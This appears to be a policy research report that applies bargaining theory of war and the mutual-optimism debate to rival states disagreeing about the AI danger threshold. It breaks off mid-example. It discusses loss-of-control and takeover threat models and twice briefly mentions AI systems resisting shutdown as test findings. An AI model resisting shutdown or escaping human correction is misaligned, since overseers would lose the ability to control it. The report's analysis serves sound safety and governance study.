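# Mutual Optimism and Private Information in Rival States' Disagreement over AI Danger Thresholds

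## Background on bargaining, war and AI danger thresholds

Two rival states are building increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments fear that people will lose control of AI at some level of capability, and both would rather halt before reaching that level. They disagree about where it is. One government thinks it is near, perhaps a generation or two of systems away. The other thinks it is far off, and that halting now would needlessly give up years of medical progress, economic growth and military strength. To halt together they have to agree on when, but a halt that the first government considers prudent seems far too early to the second.

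The bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to war, and theorists try to explain why they did not reach one. Several authors have modeled an AI race between states, some using tools from this theory, but no published model appears to combine bargaining, information that one side hides from the other, and two different estimates of where the danger begins. Applying the theory to a disagreement about AI danger therefore means extending it, and those extensions warrant less confidence than the theory of war itself, which is well established.

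### Loss of control, danger threshold, stopping point

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that is doing grave harm. Miles Brundage gives a similar account in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He describes systems that depart from human intentions while humans lose the effective ability to oversee, correct or shut them down.

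Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a fairly low bar, referring to humans losing the ability to "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report sets a higher one, since regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner for whom the term covers a "very wide spectrum" of events, and on the loosest reading it includes a chatbot slipping past a guardrail. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common definition in AI research and other safety-critical industries but did not find adequate support for one. Two governments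 that use different definitions will name different danger levels even if they agree about every fact. Careful drafting can resolve that kind of disagreement, but a disagreement that remains when both governments use the same definition is harder to resolve.

The danger threshold is the level of AI capability beyond which loss of control becomes likely. This definition is a simplification, since capability is not a single quantity and control need not be lost at a single point. According to *Signals in the Noise*, which treats loss of control as a matter of degree, earlier writers on AI safety tended to picture one decisive moment. If the chance of losing control rises with capability, the threshold can still be defined as the capability at which that chance passes a fixed probability, such as one half.

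Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control. These figures are estimates of how likely a disaster is, not of the capability at which it would set in, so they are only indirect evidence about the threshold. Still, when experts disagree this much, two governments can reasonably hold quite different estimates of where the threshold lies.

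Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use "danger threshold" in a different sense. They discuss a voluntary halt that would begin once tests detect certain hazardous capabilities, such as hacking or autonomous operation, and reject it as unworkable without verification and the threat of force. Negotiators can write that kind of trip wire into a treaty, but where they want it will depend on where they think the danger threshold in this report's sense lies, which they can only estimate.

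A stopping point is a capability level at which both states agree to halt, together with a division of the benefits. The division matters because both states must halt at the same level. A state that thinks the halt comes too early believes it is giving up a lot, and its rival may have to compensate it in another way, such as with access to AI systems, chips or markets. Brundage similarly proposes rewarding states that keep to common safety standards with early access to the commercial benefits of AI.

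### Why a shared danger might restrain both states

Unlike an ordinary weapon, an AI system that nobody controls endangers its maker as well as the enemy, so the prospect of one can restrain even a state that cares nothing for its rival's welfare. Brundage argues that neither the United States nor China, the two countries that most of this literature is about, would gain if the other's AI systems slipped entirely out of human control.

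Roussel and colleagues build a game on this idea. They call loss of control a "public cost" because it falls on both the developer and its rival. Two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field) or pause. A safe win in the race is worth 1. The harm from an uncontrolled system, C, can exceed 1, because the collapse of civilization would outweigh the benefit of any victory. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

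A rough calculation, simpler than their model, shows how the restraint works. A state certain to beat its rival would gain a prize worth 1 with probability 0.85 and lose control, with harm C, with probability 0.15. Its expected gain from racing is 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative when C exceeds about 5.7. If its leaders think losing control would be six times as bad as winning would be good, they have a selfish reason not to race.

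The full model, in which each state must also consider what its rival will do, has four regions. Both states pause when C is high enough, and both race when it is low. The region where both race is largest when the two are nearly level, because each fears that the other will pull ahead. The other two regions lie in between. In one, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause. In the other, the leader pauses but the laggard does not, because it sees a chance to overtake.

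Fear of a shared disaster competes with fear of the rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

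How much danger it takes to restrain a state depends on what it could gain by going ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a small model of this choice. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each state, a catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and a state that breaks the agreement first has some chance of winning the race that follows. Suppose that winning is worth 2 and, for simplicity, that losing is worth 0. A state with an even chance of winning if it breaks first is indifferent when there is no danger (0.5 × 2 = 1), so any chance of a common catastrophe makes keeping the agreement the better choice. If its chance of winning is 90 percent, keeping the agreement is better only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 44 percent.

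All these dangers are dangers as officials perceive them. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on what they believe losing control would cost, whether or not they are right. But their model gives both states the same 15 percent risk and only two options, racing or pausing, so it cannot represent two states that fear the same disaster but expect it at different levels of capability. Such states would both have a reason to stop at some point, but could disagree about where. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that even actors who try to behave responsibly will disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

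### Fearon's puzzle and the bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars recur even though they are costly. He sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while their citizens bear the costs, and focuses on leaders who choose to fight even when they account for the costs correctly.

Rational states could avoid the deaths and expense of a war by agreeing beforehand to something like the division of territory or influence it would produce. An explanation of war between them therefore has to show what prevented such an agreement. The usual explanations do not show this, though they may be true. One is that no world government exists to prevent war, and another is that each side may expect to gain more by fighting than it loses.

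Fearon formalizes the argument in a simple model. The prize is worth 1. A settlement gives state A a share x and state B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize; A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. War costs A cA and B cB, both measured relative to the value of the prize. If both states' leaders are risk-neutral, A expects p − cA from war and B expects 1 − p − cB.

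These are the two states' reservation values, which are what each expects to get without an agreement, given its own beliefs. A prefers a settlement to war whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers one whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, x is less than p + cB. Both states therefore prefer any share for A between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

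If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Together they expect 0.8 from a prize worth 1, because fighting costs them 0.2 in total. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore leaves both better off than war. At x = 0.6, for instance, A gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3.

If A's army grows and p rises to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9, but its width doesn't change. A can demand better terms because it is stronger, and B, knowing this, should concede them. An imbalance of power therefore does not by itself explain war, which is perhaps the model's least intuitive consequence.

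The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks especially strong. The states know that A has some true probability of winning, even if their estimates of it differ. Their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And the prize is divisible, so negotiators can hand over a share of 0.6.

Why, then, do rational states ever fight? Fearon allows three explanations:

- States can have private information about their strength or resolve, meaning facts that bear on the bargain and that the other side cannot observe, together with an incentive to misrepresent them.
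- They can face a commitment problem, in which an agreement fails because one side expects the other to break it later, even though both know all the facts.
- The stakes can be indivisible, as when two princes claim one throne, though Fearon doubts that this explains much, because states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to another issue.

### What plays the part of war

In the model, two things can take the place of war between AI rivals. One is the race that continues if they reach no agreement. Like a war, it is a gamble over who will come out ahead, and it consumes resources that a settlement would save. Rendall and colleagues list some less obvious harms: a race leaves less time to work out how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, draws money and people away from that work, and makes it harder for the racing states to cooperate on it. Each of these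 raises the chance of losing control of AI systems, which is the greatest harm for a state that takes the danger seriously.

The other is an attack on the rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of such attacks. Spies first collect details of the project. Insiders or hackers then tamper with training data or quietly degrade a training run, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the data center, and finally a wider war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two motives for attacking: a state might want to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, or it might expect the rival to build something that nobody can control. The second motive can be strong for a state that thinks the danger threshold is near, even if it does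 not object to the rival's intentions.

The model carries over as follows.

| In Fearon's model | Between AI rivals |
|---|---|
| The prize, worth 1 | The benefits of advanced AI, such as wealth, security and influence |
| A settlement, x | A stopping point: a capability level and a division of the benefits |
| War | The race without agreement, or an attack on the rival's project |
| A's chance of winning, p | A's chance of coming out ahead |
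| The costs, cA and cB | Spending, damage, and the risk of loss of control as each state sees it |

The last row contains the main novelty. In a war over territory, each side has a rough idea of what it stands to lose by fighting. In an AI race, much of the expected loss comes from the chance of a disaster, and a state's estimate of that chance depends on where it places the danger threshold. A government that thinks the threshold is far off expects to lose fairly little by racing and will want a lot in exchange for stopping, while one that thinks it is near expects the race to be ruinous and would accept much less. States that disagree about the threshold therefore also disagree about what each can expect without an agreement, and so about which agreements are worth having.

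Indivisibility seems no more of an obstacle to a bargain here than in Fearon's original account. Two states cannot divide a single capability level between them as they would a province. But the levels are finely graded, and the benefits of AI are easy enough to divide that states can trade concessions on the level for concessions on the benefits.

Scholars disagree about how dangerous the alternatives to agreement are. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, such as training an AI model. But they add that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw the other gaining a decisive advantage. Fearon is more skeptical. In his chapter in the Perry World House volume, he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free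 a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so the prospect of a rival getting it first does not justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attack.

In his 1995 model, this is good news. The costs of war, cA and cB, are measured relative to the prize, so if less is at stake militarily, the same war has higher relative costs and the bargaining range is wider. His skepticism does not extend to AI systems that threaten security through their own agency, a category that includes loss of control. He writes that he has no considered views on those.

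Two related papers apply the theory to different problems from the one in this report. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signaling games by Fearon and by Robert Powell to states competing over powerful AI. There, the rival doesn't know whether the leading state would use a decisive advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty, and the danger is that the rival will attack preventively. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2026) applies the bargaining model to war between AI systems and humanity, whereas this report is about two states bargaining over AI.

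### Disagreeing about power and disagreeing about danger

Disagreement over AI danger thresholds differs in one important way from disagreement over who would win a war. Whatever makes state A more likely to win a war makes state B less likely to win by the same amount, so good news for one is bad news for the other. The danger threshold is a fact about the technology and is the same for both states. If it turns out to be closer than anyone thought, that is bad news for both.

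The threshold depends in part on how well people know how to control AI systems, so a state with better methods might safely go somewhat further than its rival. But methods can be copied or given away, and a system that escapes from the less careful state can also do damage in the other. For most purposes, it is fair to treat the two states as facing the same threshold, with different estimates of where it is.

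When researchers in one country find that an AI system resists being shut down, they also learn something about the other country's systems, as long as both countries build them in similar ways. Testing one country's missiles, by contrast, reveals little about the other's.

If both sides in a territorial dispute are certain that they would win a war, an outsider can tell from their estimates alone that at least one of them is wrong. By contrast, two states that both place the AI danger threshold far off agree with each other but may both be badly wrong, so the lack of disagreement is not reassuring.

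War, though terrible, at least reveals which side was stronger, whereas an AI race can reveal where the danger threshold lay only when somebody crosses it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that after a loss of control there may be no way back to a safer arrangement.

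## Mutual optimism as a cause of war

Private information is one of Fearon's three explanations for war between rational states, and its best-known version concerns disagreement over who would win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had already made this argument in *The Causes of War*. He wrote that wars usually follow a diplomatic crisis, which the two sides cannot resolve because they hold "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Each expects to do well by fighting, so each demands more than the other will give. This is usually called mutual optimism, meaning that both sides expect to do so well without a settlement that their expectations cannot both be right. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, count it among the most widely accepted explanations of war.

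### The arithmetic of optimism

In Fearon's basic model, both states know A's chance of winning, p. Suppose instead that each has its own estimate. A thinks it would win with probability pA, and B thinks that B would win with probability pB. A will then accept no less than pA − cA, and B no less than pB − cB. Since the prize is worth 1, no settlement satisfies both when these two minimum demands sum to more than 1, that is, when

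pA + pB > 1 + cA + cB.

Because war is costly, two states can both be somewhat overconfident and still settle peacefully. If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, some split is acceptable to both as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning sum to no more than 1.2. Two states that each put their chance at 0.55 cannot both be right, but each would settle for 0.45 of the prize, so both would accept an even split. If each puts its chance at 0.7, each insists on 0.6, and no split satisfies both.

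Mutual optimism can cause war even when one side expects to lose. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.4, B expects to lose. But A insists on 0.8 of what is in dispute and B on 0.3, which add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both.

The bargaining range disappears only when the two estimates sum to more than 1 + cA + cB. Some writers use "mutual optimism" for any sum above 1, but limiting the term to sums above this higher threshold makes it more useful for explaining war.

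### Why the two sides do not compare notes

Fearon thought this explanation incomplete. If A and B disagree about who would win, at least one of them is missing something, and since war harms both, they have good reason to find out what it is before they fight. If they shared what they know and both reasoned correctly from it, their estimates would converge and a settlement would be possible again.

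His answer was that each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A does not.

| | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| What A expects from war | 60 | 20 |
| What B expects from war | 20 | 60 |
| The most A can demand without war | 80 | 40 |

If B is strong, it wants A to know, because A would then demand only 40. But if A took B's word for it, a weak B would also claim to be strong and keep 60 instead of 20. A therefore learns nothing from B's claim. Slantchev and Tarar write that the central problem in a crisis is that the strong cannot reveal their strength.

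B could try to prove its strength by showing A its war plans or new weapons, but A might then find a way to counter them. B could instead send a costly signal, such as mobilizing its army, which A would believe because a bluffing state would be unwilling to do it. Often the bluffing state would be unwilling because the signal itself creates a risk of war, so an attempt to correct a rival's optimism can start the war it was supposed to prevent.

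### The gamble over demands

A must make a demand without knowing whether B is weak or strong. If A demands 40, both types accept and A gets 40. If A demands 80, a weak B accepts, but a strong B fights and A is left with 20. Let q be the probability A assigns to B being weak. Demanding 80 then gives A an average of 80q + 20(1 − q), or 20 + 60q, which is more than 40 when q is greater than 1/3.

If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is weak, it demands 80, because that demand yields 44 on average. If B turns out to be strong, they go to war. A knew this risk and judged that the better terms were worth it, so its demand was not a mistake. Slantchev and Tarar call this the risk-return trade-off.

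This differs slightly from Blainey's explanation, however. A estimates its chance of winning as 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, and a strong B estimates its chance as 0.7. The two estimates sum to 1 + 0.4q, which exceeds the limit of 1.2 only when q is greater than 1/2. When q is between 1/3 and 1/2, A gambles and a strong B fights, even though both would prefer some settlements to war by their own estimates. If q is 0.4, for instance, A expects 36 from war and a strong B expects 60, so any division that gives A between 36 and 40 would leave both better off. A does not propose one because a weak B would accept a division that gives A twice as much.

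Private information can therefore cause a war without emptying the bargaining range. If the range is empty, a mediator cannot find acceptable terms until at least one side changes its estimate. But when acceptable terms exist and A is gambling on better ones, preventing the war means making A less tempted to hold out.

### Fey and Ramsay's theorem

Fey and Ramsay (2007) raised a more radical objection in *Mutual Optimism and War*. They concluded that each side's private reasons to expect success could not lead two rational states to both choose to fight. They introduced the argument with a game of dice.

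Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own result. They then announce at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, the higher number wins. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, a tie is worth nothing, and each player pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, nobody gains or loses.

If Alice considered only her own die, she would play on a 4, 5 or 6. A 4 beats three of Bob's possible rolls and loses to two, for an average gain of 1/6, which is more than the fee. Bob would reason the same way. But the game goes ahead only if both players agree, and Bob declines with a 3 or less. So if Alice has a 4 and Bob agrees to play, he must have at least a 4, and she can at best tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. Anyone who still agrees to play must then have a 5 or a 6, so a player with a 5 can at best tie and should also decline. That leaves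 only the 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and still pay the fee, so neither ever plays, whatever the roll.

Governments have secret reports about their troops, weapons and allies. A government with an encouraging report should ask why its rival, which has its own report, is also willing to fight. The rival's willingness is evidence that the government's chances are worse than its own report alone suggests. Once both governments take the other's willingness to fight into account, at least one of them prefers to settle.

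The general theorem rests on several assumptions. War requires the consent of both sides. Either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that do not depend on which of them asked for it. The two have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. And when war comes it is common knowledge: each side knows that it is about to happen, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Fey and Ramsay then argue by contradiction:

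1. Suppose that there are some circumstances in which war happens. In each of them, both sides must expect at least as much from war, after its costs, as from the settlement. Otherwise one of them would have chosen the settlement.
2. Because war is common knowledge, both sides know that they are in one of these circumstances. If war looks at least as good as the settlement to A in every one of them, it also looks at least as good on average across all of them. The same is true of B, which averages over the same circumstances with the same prior.
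3. Add the two averages together. In every circumstance the true chances of winning sum to 1, and so do the shares in the settlement. The result is that 1 minus the costs of war must be at least 1. Since war costs something, this is impossible.

The private estimates cannot conflict on average across all the cases in which both sides would fight, although they can still conflict in any one case, as when Alice and Bob both roll a 6. Each side knows that it is in one of the cases in which both would fight.

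The idea goes back to Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. Suppose two rational people start with the same prior, receive different information and each arrive at a probability for some event. If these probabilities are common knowledge between them, they must be equal, because each person can infer something about the other's evidence from the other's refusal to change their estimate. Economists later showed that it cannot be common knowledge between two such people that both expect to gain from betting against each other on a risky asset. Fey and Ramsay extended this result to war, where the outcome of a settlement may be as uncertain as the outcome of fighting.

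The theorem still holds when leaders are irrational in some ways, such as ignoring unwelcome information or failing to notice what a silence implies. It can fail when they rule out the truth, for example by refusing to consider that their army might lose when it is certain to lose.

Fey and Ramsay suggest that historians should therefore re-examine wars they have attributed to mutual optimism, including the First World War. They quote Helmuth von Moltke, who wanted Germany to fight Russia while it could still "emerge fairly well from the struggle". His remark points to a commitment problem rather than confidence in victory, since he expected Germany to be weaker later.

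### Whether a state can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar objected to the assumption that war needs both sides' consent. Alice can stop the dice game by declining, even if Bob wants to play, but a state that prefers war to the terms on offer can attack without its rival's consent.

Slantchev and Tarar illustrate the problem with two equally matched states. War would cost each a quarter of the prize, so each expects 1/4 from fighting. The available settlement gives the first state 4/5 and the second 1/5. The second state would therefore rather fight, even though both states have complete information. In Fey and Ramsay's model it cannot, because the first state can choose the settlement for both. The model thus produces peace in a case where optimism plays no part and war should occur. They conclude that the theorem has nothing to do with mutual optimism.

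Fey and Ramsay had said that they did not intend their assumptions to describe every crisis realistically. They wanted a setting in which optimism was the only possible cause of war, to test whether optimism alone could produce one. Their theorem shows that confidence on both sides cannot make two rational states choose a war that either could call off, but it leaves open whether such confidence can lead to war when either state can start one.

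The two pairs of authors also disagreed about what happens just before the fighting. When a strong B refuses A's demand for 80, A learns that B is strong, and A would now rather take 40 than fight for an expected 20. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the two capitals had a hotline, A would use it to lower its demand, and that war breaks out only because A cannot make another offer in the model.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that if a hotline could always prevent war, the results would be absurd. A state satisfied with the status quo could keep calling with offers it knew the other would refuse. The dissatisfied state could then never carry out its threat to go to war, so it would never get concessions.

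They add that one refusal may not end A's optimism when B could be of more than two types. In one version of their model, B might have a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of winning, and war costs each side a tenth of the prize. Suppose A thinks there is a one-third chance that B is the middle type and a 30 percent chance that B is the strongest. A first offers terms that only the weakest type would accept. If B refuses, A raises its estimate of the chance that B is the strongest type to about 47 percent. That is still low enough for A to gamble again and offer terms that the strongest type would reject.

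Slantchev and Tarar also question how much a rival's willingness to fight reveals. In a market, a trader with unfavorable private information has no reason to pretend to want the trade, so willingness to trade is a reliable sign of favorable information. But in a crisis, a weak state may act ready to fight, hoping the other side will back down. A government that sees its rival preparing for war therefore cannot reason as confidently as Alice does about Bob. This seems to me the most damaging of their points, because bluffing is common in real crises.

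### War without optimism

Fey and Ramsay returned to the question with models in which either side can start a war. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, a 2011 draft, fixes the terms of the settlement in advance and lets each state choose between accepting them and attacking. In this model, there is always some risk of war if either state might have private information that makes war look better than the settlement. Mutual optimism may be present when war breaks out, but it is never necessary, because one optimistic state is enough.

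They compare this to an office shared by two students, either of whom can turn on the light. If the light is on and both are in, it would be a mistake to think that it takes two students to light the room.

War is possible in the model even when neither state is optimistic. Suppose a settlement would give each state half the prize, and war would cost each a tenth of the prize. Two thirds of states are sound and one third have a hidden vulnerability. A sound state beats a vulnerable one 65 percent of the time, and all other wars are even. On average, a sound state wins 55 percent of its wars, which is worth 45 percent of the prize after costs, so it prefers the settlement.

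But a state's decision to attack matters only when its rival holds back, because otherwise war happens anyway. If sound states attack and vulnerable ones do not, a rival that holds back must be vulnerable. Attacking it is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, which is more than half. Sound states therefore attack, and war follows in eight cases out of nine. The model also has a peaceful equilibrium, in which no state attacks because none expects the others to.

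Reasoning about a rival's choice can promote peace or war, depending on whether war requires both states to choose it or one can start it alone. Alice could play only if Bob was also willing, so she learned from his willingness that he was strong and became more cautious. Here one state can start a war alone, and a state that learns from its rival's restraint that the rival is weak becomes more aggressive.

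Fey and Ramsay's later paper, *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), turns to models in which the states bargain over the terms. It argues that Slantchev and Tarar's claim that war occurs in their model if and only if both sides are optimistic is circular, because they count A as optimistic exactly when it is confident enough to gamble. Also, once A is gambling, greater optimism makes war less likely. In the example with a prize of 100, if A's beliefs are accurate, the risk of war is almost two in three when q is just above 1/3, but one in ten when q is 0.9. A demands 80 in both cases, but at the higher q it is much more likely to be facing a weak B, which accepts.

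The 2016 paper also has an example in which both states have private information. Each state's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the stronger state's chance of victory runs from 50 to 75 percent, and fighting loses each side a tenth of the prize's value. The two states' estimates of their chances are far enough apart to rule out a settlement in only 2 percent of possible pairings. Yet in the equilibrium that Fey and Ramsay calculate, war occurs in roughly three quarters of the pairings. A strong state makes a large demand to show that it is strong, which tempts somewhat weaker states to do the same. The rival therefore has to refuse large demands often enough to discourage them.

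These results depend on one state making a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, but real negotiators can usually make another if the first is rejected. The 75 percent figure therefore does not show how often states fight. Even so, a failure to agree is still only weak evidence of mutual optimism, because uncertainty about a rival's strength can make negotiations fail by itself.

### Evidence from history and the laboratory

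Mutual optimism is hard to test because historians can seldom observe what leaders on both sides believed about their chances. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (Serena, 2019) cites several attempts to test it. Lindsey used naval battles in the age of sail, Lai studied military mobilization, and Bas and Schub studied secret alliances. Secret alliances are useful here because they give a state a reason for confidence that its rival cannot see. Quek, and separately Tingley and Wang, ran laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter can control what each participant knows.

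Evidence of this kind can show whether hidden advantages make conflict more likely, but it is less able to show why. A state with a secret ally may fight because the two sides' estimates of who would win leave no settlement both would accept, or because a rival that doesn't know about the ally takes a risk and demands too much. Both explanations predict more conflict where there are more secrets.

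In other experiments, people often don't reason like Alice. Serena cites research on the winner's curse, in which bidders who each have private information about an object's value pay too much for it. The highest bidder tends to be the one with the most favorable information, and people who overlook this overestimate the object's value. He also cites a study in which eBay sellers disproportionately ended their auctions at the times of day when the most bidders were online, apparently without allowing for other sellers doing the same.

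If leaders make similar mistakes, a rival's willingness to fight will not reduce their confidence as much as Fey and Ramsay's theorem requires, and Blainey's explanation regains some plausibility. Governments have intelligence services whose job is to assess what a rival knows, so they may do better than online sellers. But governments face few crises of this kind, so they get far less practice than auction bidders, who can take part in hundreds of auctions.

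### Halting takes two, continuing takes one

Alice can stop the dice game for both players, but a state that halts its own AI development does not stop its rival's. Both states must agree to a joint halt, so either can keep the race going. This difference matters most to Fey and Ramsay's original theorem, which therefore offers little reassurance about an AI race. Their 2011 models, in which either side can choose to fight, are closer to an AI race. In those models, a single state that expects to do better without a settlement is enough to create a risk of conflict.

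The analogy between war and an AI race is imperfect. War begins at a particular moment and usually cuts negotiations short, whereas states can race and negotiate at the same time, so a state whose first proposal fails can make another. But the race continues while they talk, so a state that benefits from racing has little to lose by stalling. Its rival can then offer better terms, accept the delay or resort to sabotage, which also requires only one state to act. A race is also easier to hide than a war. If a government can train a powerful system in secret, the two sides may not even have common knowledge of whether they are still racing.

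A state should interpret its rival's willingness to halt differently depending on what kind of private information the rival has. No published model seems to address this problem, but models of war suggest how to reason about it.

Suppose first that the rival's secrets are mainly about its own progress in AI. Struggling states will be keener to halt than states about to pull ahead, so an offer to halt looks like weakness. As with the sound and vulnerable states, this could tempt the other side to press on.

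If the rival's secrets are mainly about the danger, such as alarming test results, its offer to halt suggests that the danger threshold is nearer than the other side thought. Since the threshold is much the same for both, the other side has a reason to accept.

The same offer can thus encourage a state to race or to stop. A government that receives one may not know how to interpret it, and will probably interpret it to fit what it already believes about its rival.

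### Disagreement without a common prior

So far the two sides have disagreed only because they have different information. Smith and Stam (2004) dropped this assumption, let states start out with different beliefs, and showed that war can result. Fey and Ramsay responded with *The Common Priors Assumption* (2006), a comment in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and Smith and Stam replied in the same journal that year.

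In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay concede that their theorem depends on the common prior and that without it states may fight because of mutual optimism. They prefer to keep the assumption because it forces a theorist to explain where a disagreement comes from. A model that gives two states different priors can produce a war without explaining why the priors differ. They also prove that any model with different priors has an equivalent in which the states share a prior but make mistakes in processing information, and vice versa. The two kinds of model predict the same choices, so observing states' behavior cannot show which is right.

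When two governments disagree about AI, the source of their disagreement determines what they can achieve by exchanging evidence. For example, one government might put the probability that the danger threshold is near at 80 percent while the other puts it at 20 percent.

The two governments might have reached these figures because they had different information. Suppose both began at 50 percent. The first then ran a test whose result was four times as likely if the threshold was near as if it was far off, and the second ran a separate test whose result favored a distant threshold by the same ratio. If they share the results, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and both governments agree again on 50 percent.

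Or the two governments might have put the probability that the threshold is near at 80 and 20 percent before seeing any evidence. Suppose they now run a test together, and the result is four times as likely if the threshold is near. The first government's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94 percent. The second government's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their estimates are still 44 percentage points apart.

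In the second case, the rival's behavior is not informative either. A government that already attributes its rival's confidence to a different starting point has no reason to think the rival knows something it does not, so it never begins the reasoning that stopped Alice and Bob from playing.

More evidence would still help. After three more results like the first, the two governments' estimates would be about 99.9 and 98.5 percent. This assumes they agree about what each result means, which they may not. If one government takes a model's attempt to avoid shutdown as a warning and the other takes it as a quirk of the test, the same result can move their estimates by very different amounts, or in opposite directions.

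It is hard to say how much of the present disagreement about AI comes from private information and how much from different priors. Researchers who have read much of the same published work still differ widely about the risk of catastrophe, which suggests that private information is not the whole explanation. But governments and AI companies hold unpublished test results, and exchanging those results would probably narrow the disagreement between two rival states without necessarily ending it.

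## When disagreement leaves no acceptable stopping point

Two governments that exchange test results and still disagree about where the danger threshold lies may be able to agree on a joint halt. In Fearon's model, states with conflicting estimates of who would win a war can still settle if the gap between their estimates is small relative to the cost of fighting, and something similar holds for conflicting estimates of danger. The exact condition is an extension of his model derived here, not a published result. It implies that disagreement about the threshold usually blocks a deal only when combined with another obstacle, such as benefits that negotiators cannot divide or one government's belief that it could sabotage the other.

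### The smallest share a state would accept

Suppose the two states, A and B, could stop at capability level s, which would give them benefits worth s to divide. State i (either A or B) believes that s is past the danger threshold with probability Fi(s). For simplicity, assume that people always lose control past the threshold and never before it. If they lose control, there are no benefits to divide, and each state loses L. Without an agreement, state i expects its reservation value, wi.

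If an agreement gives state i a share x of the benefits, the state expects to receive xs with probability 1 − Fi(s) and to lose L with probability Fi(s). It accepts when

(1 − Fi(s))xs − Fi(s)L ≥ wi.

Rearranging gives the smallest share it would accept at that level:

(wi + Fi(s)L) / ((1 − Fi(s))s).

The two states can stop at a point s if the smallest shares of the benefits they would accept there add to 1 or less. If these shares add to more than 1 at every s, no stopping point is acceptable to both states. If the calculation gives a negative share for a state, that state would accept the stop even with none of the benefits, so its smallest share counts as zero.

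A state that fears the danger demands more for stopping at a high level, because it wants compensation for the risk it still sees there. But it also expects the race to end badly, which lowers its reservation value and makes it willing to accept less. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what the state could do if the talks failed.

Fi(s) is a degree of belief, and nobody can measure it the way they would measure a machine's failure rate. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, lists prominent people's estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at 20, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25. Treating such numbers like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision, according to the essay. Christiano (2026), who used to head safety at the US government's main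 AI agency, gives a higher figure in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. These estimates cover AI development as a whole, whereas Fi(s) requires a separate estimate for each level of capability. The example below uses a wider gap than the one between Amodei and Christiano to make it easier to see how disagreement works.

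### An example with three possible stops

Suppose that negotiators can choose between stops at 40, 60 and 80, in arbitrary units, and that each yields that much to divide. If they fail, the race runs to 100 and the winner takes all 100. Both governments agree that A would win with probability 0.6. Racing costs each of them 5, and a loss of control would cost each of them 100. They disagree only about the danger:

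| Level of capability | A's estimate of the chance of disaster | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 2% |
| 60 | 2% | 20% |
| 80 | 5% | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 80% |

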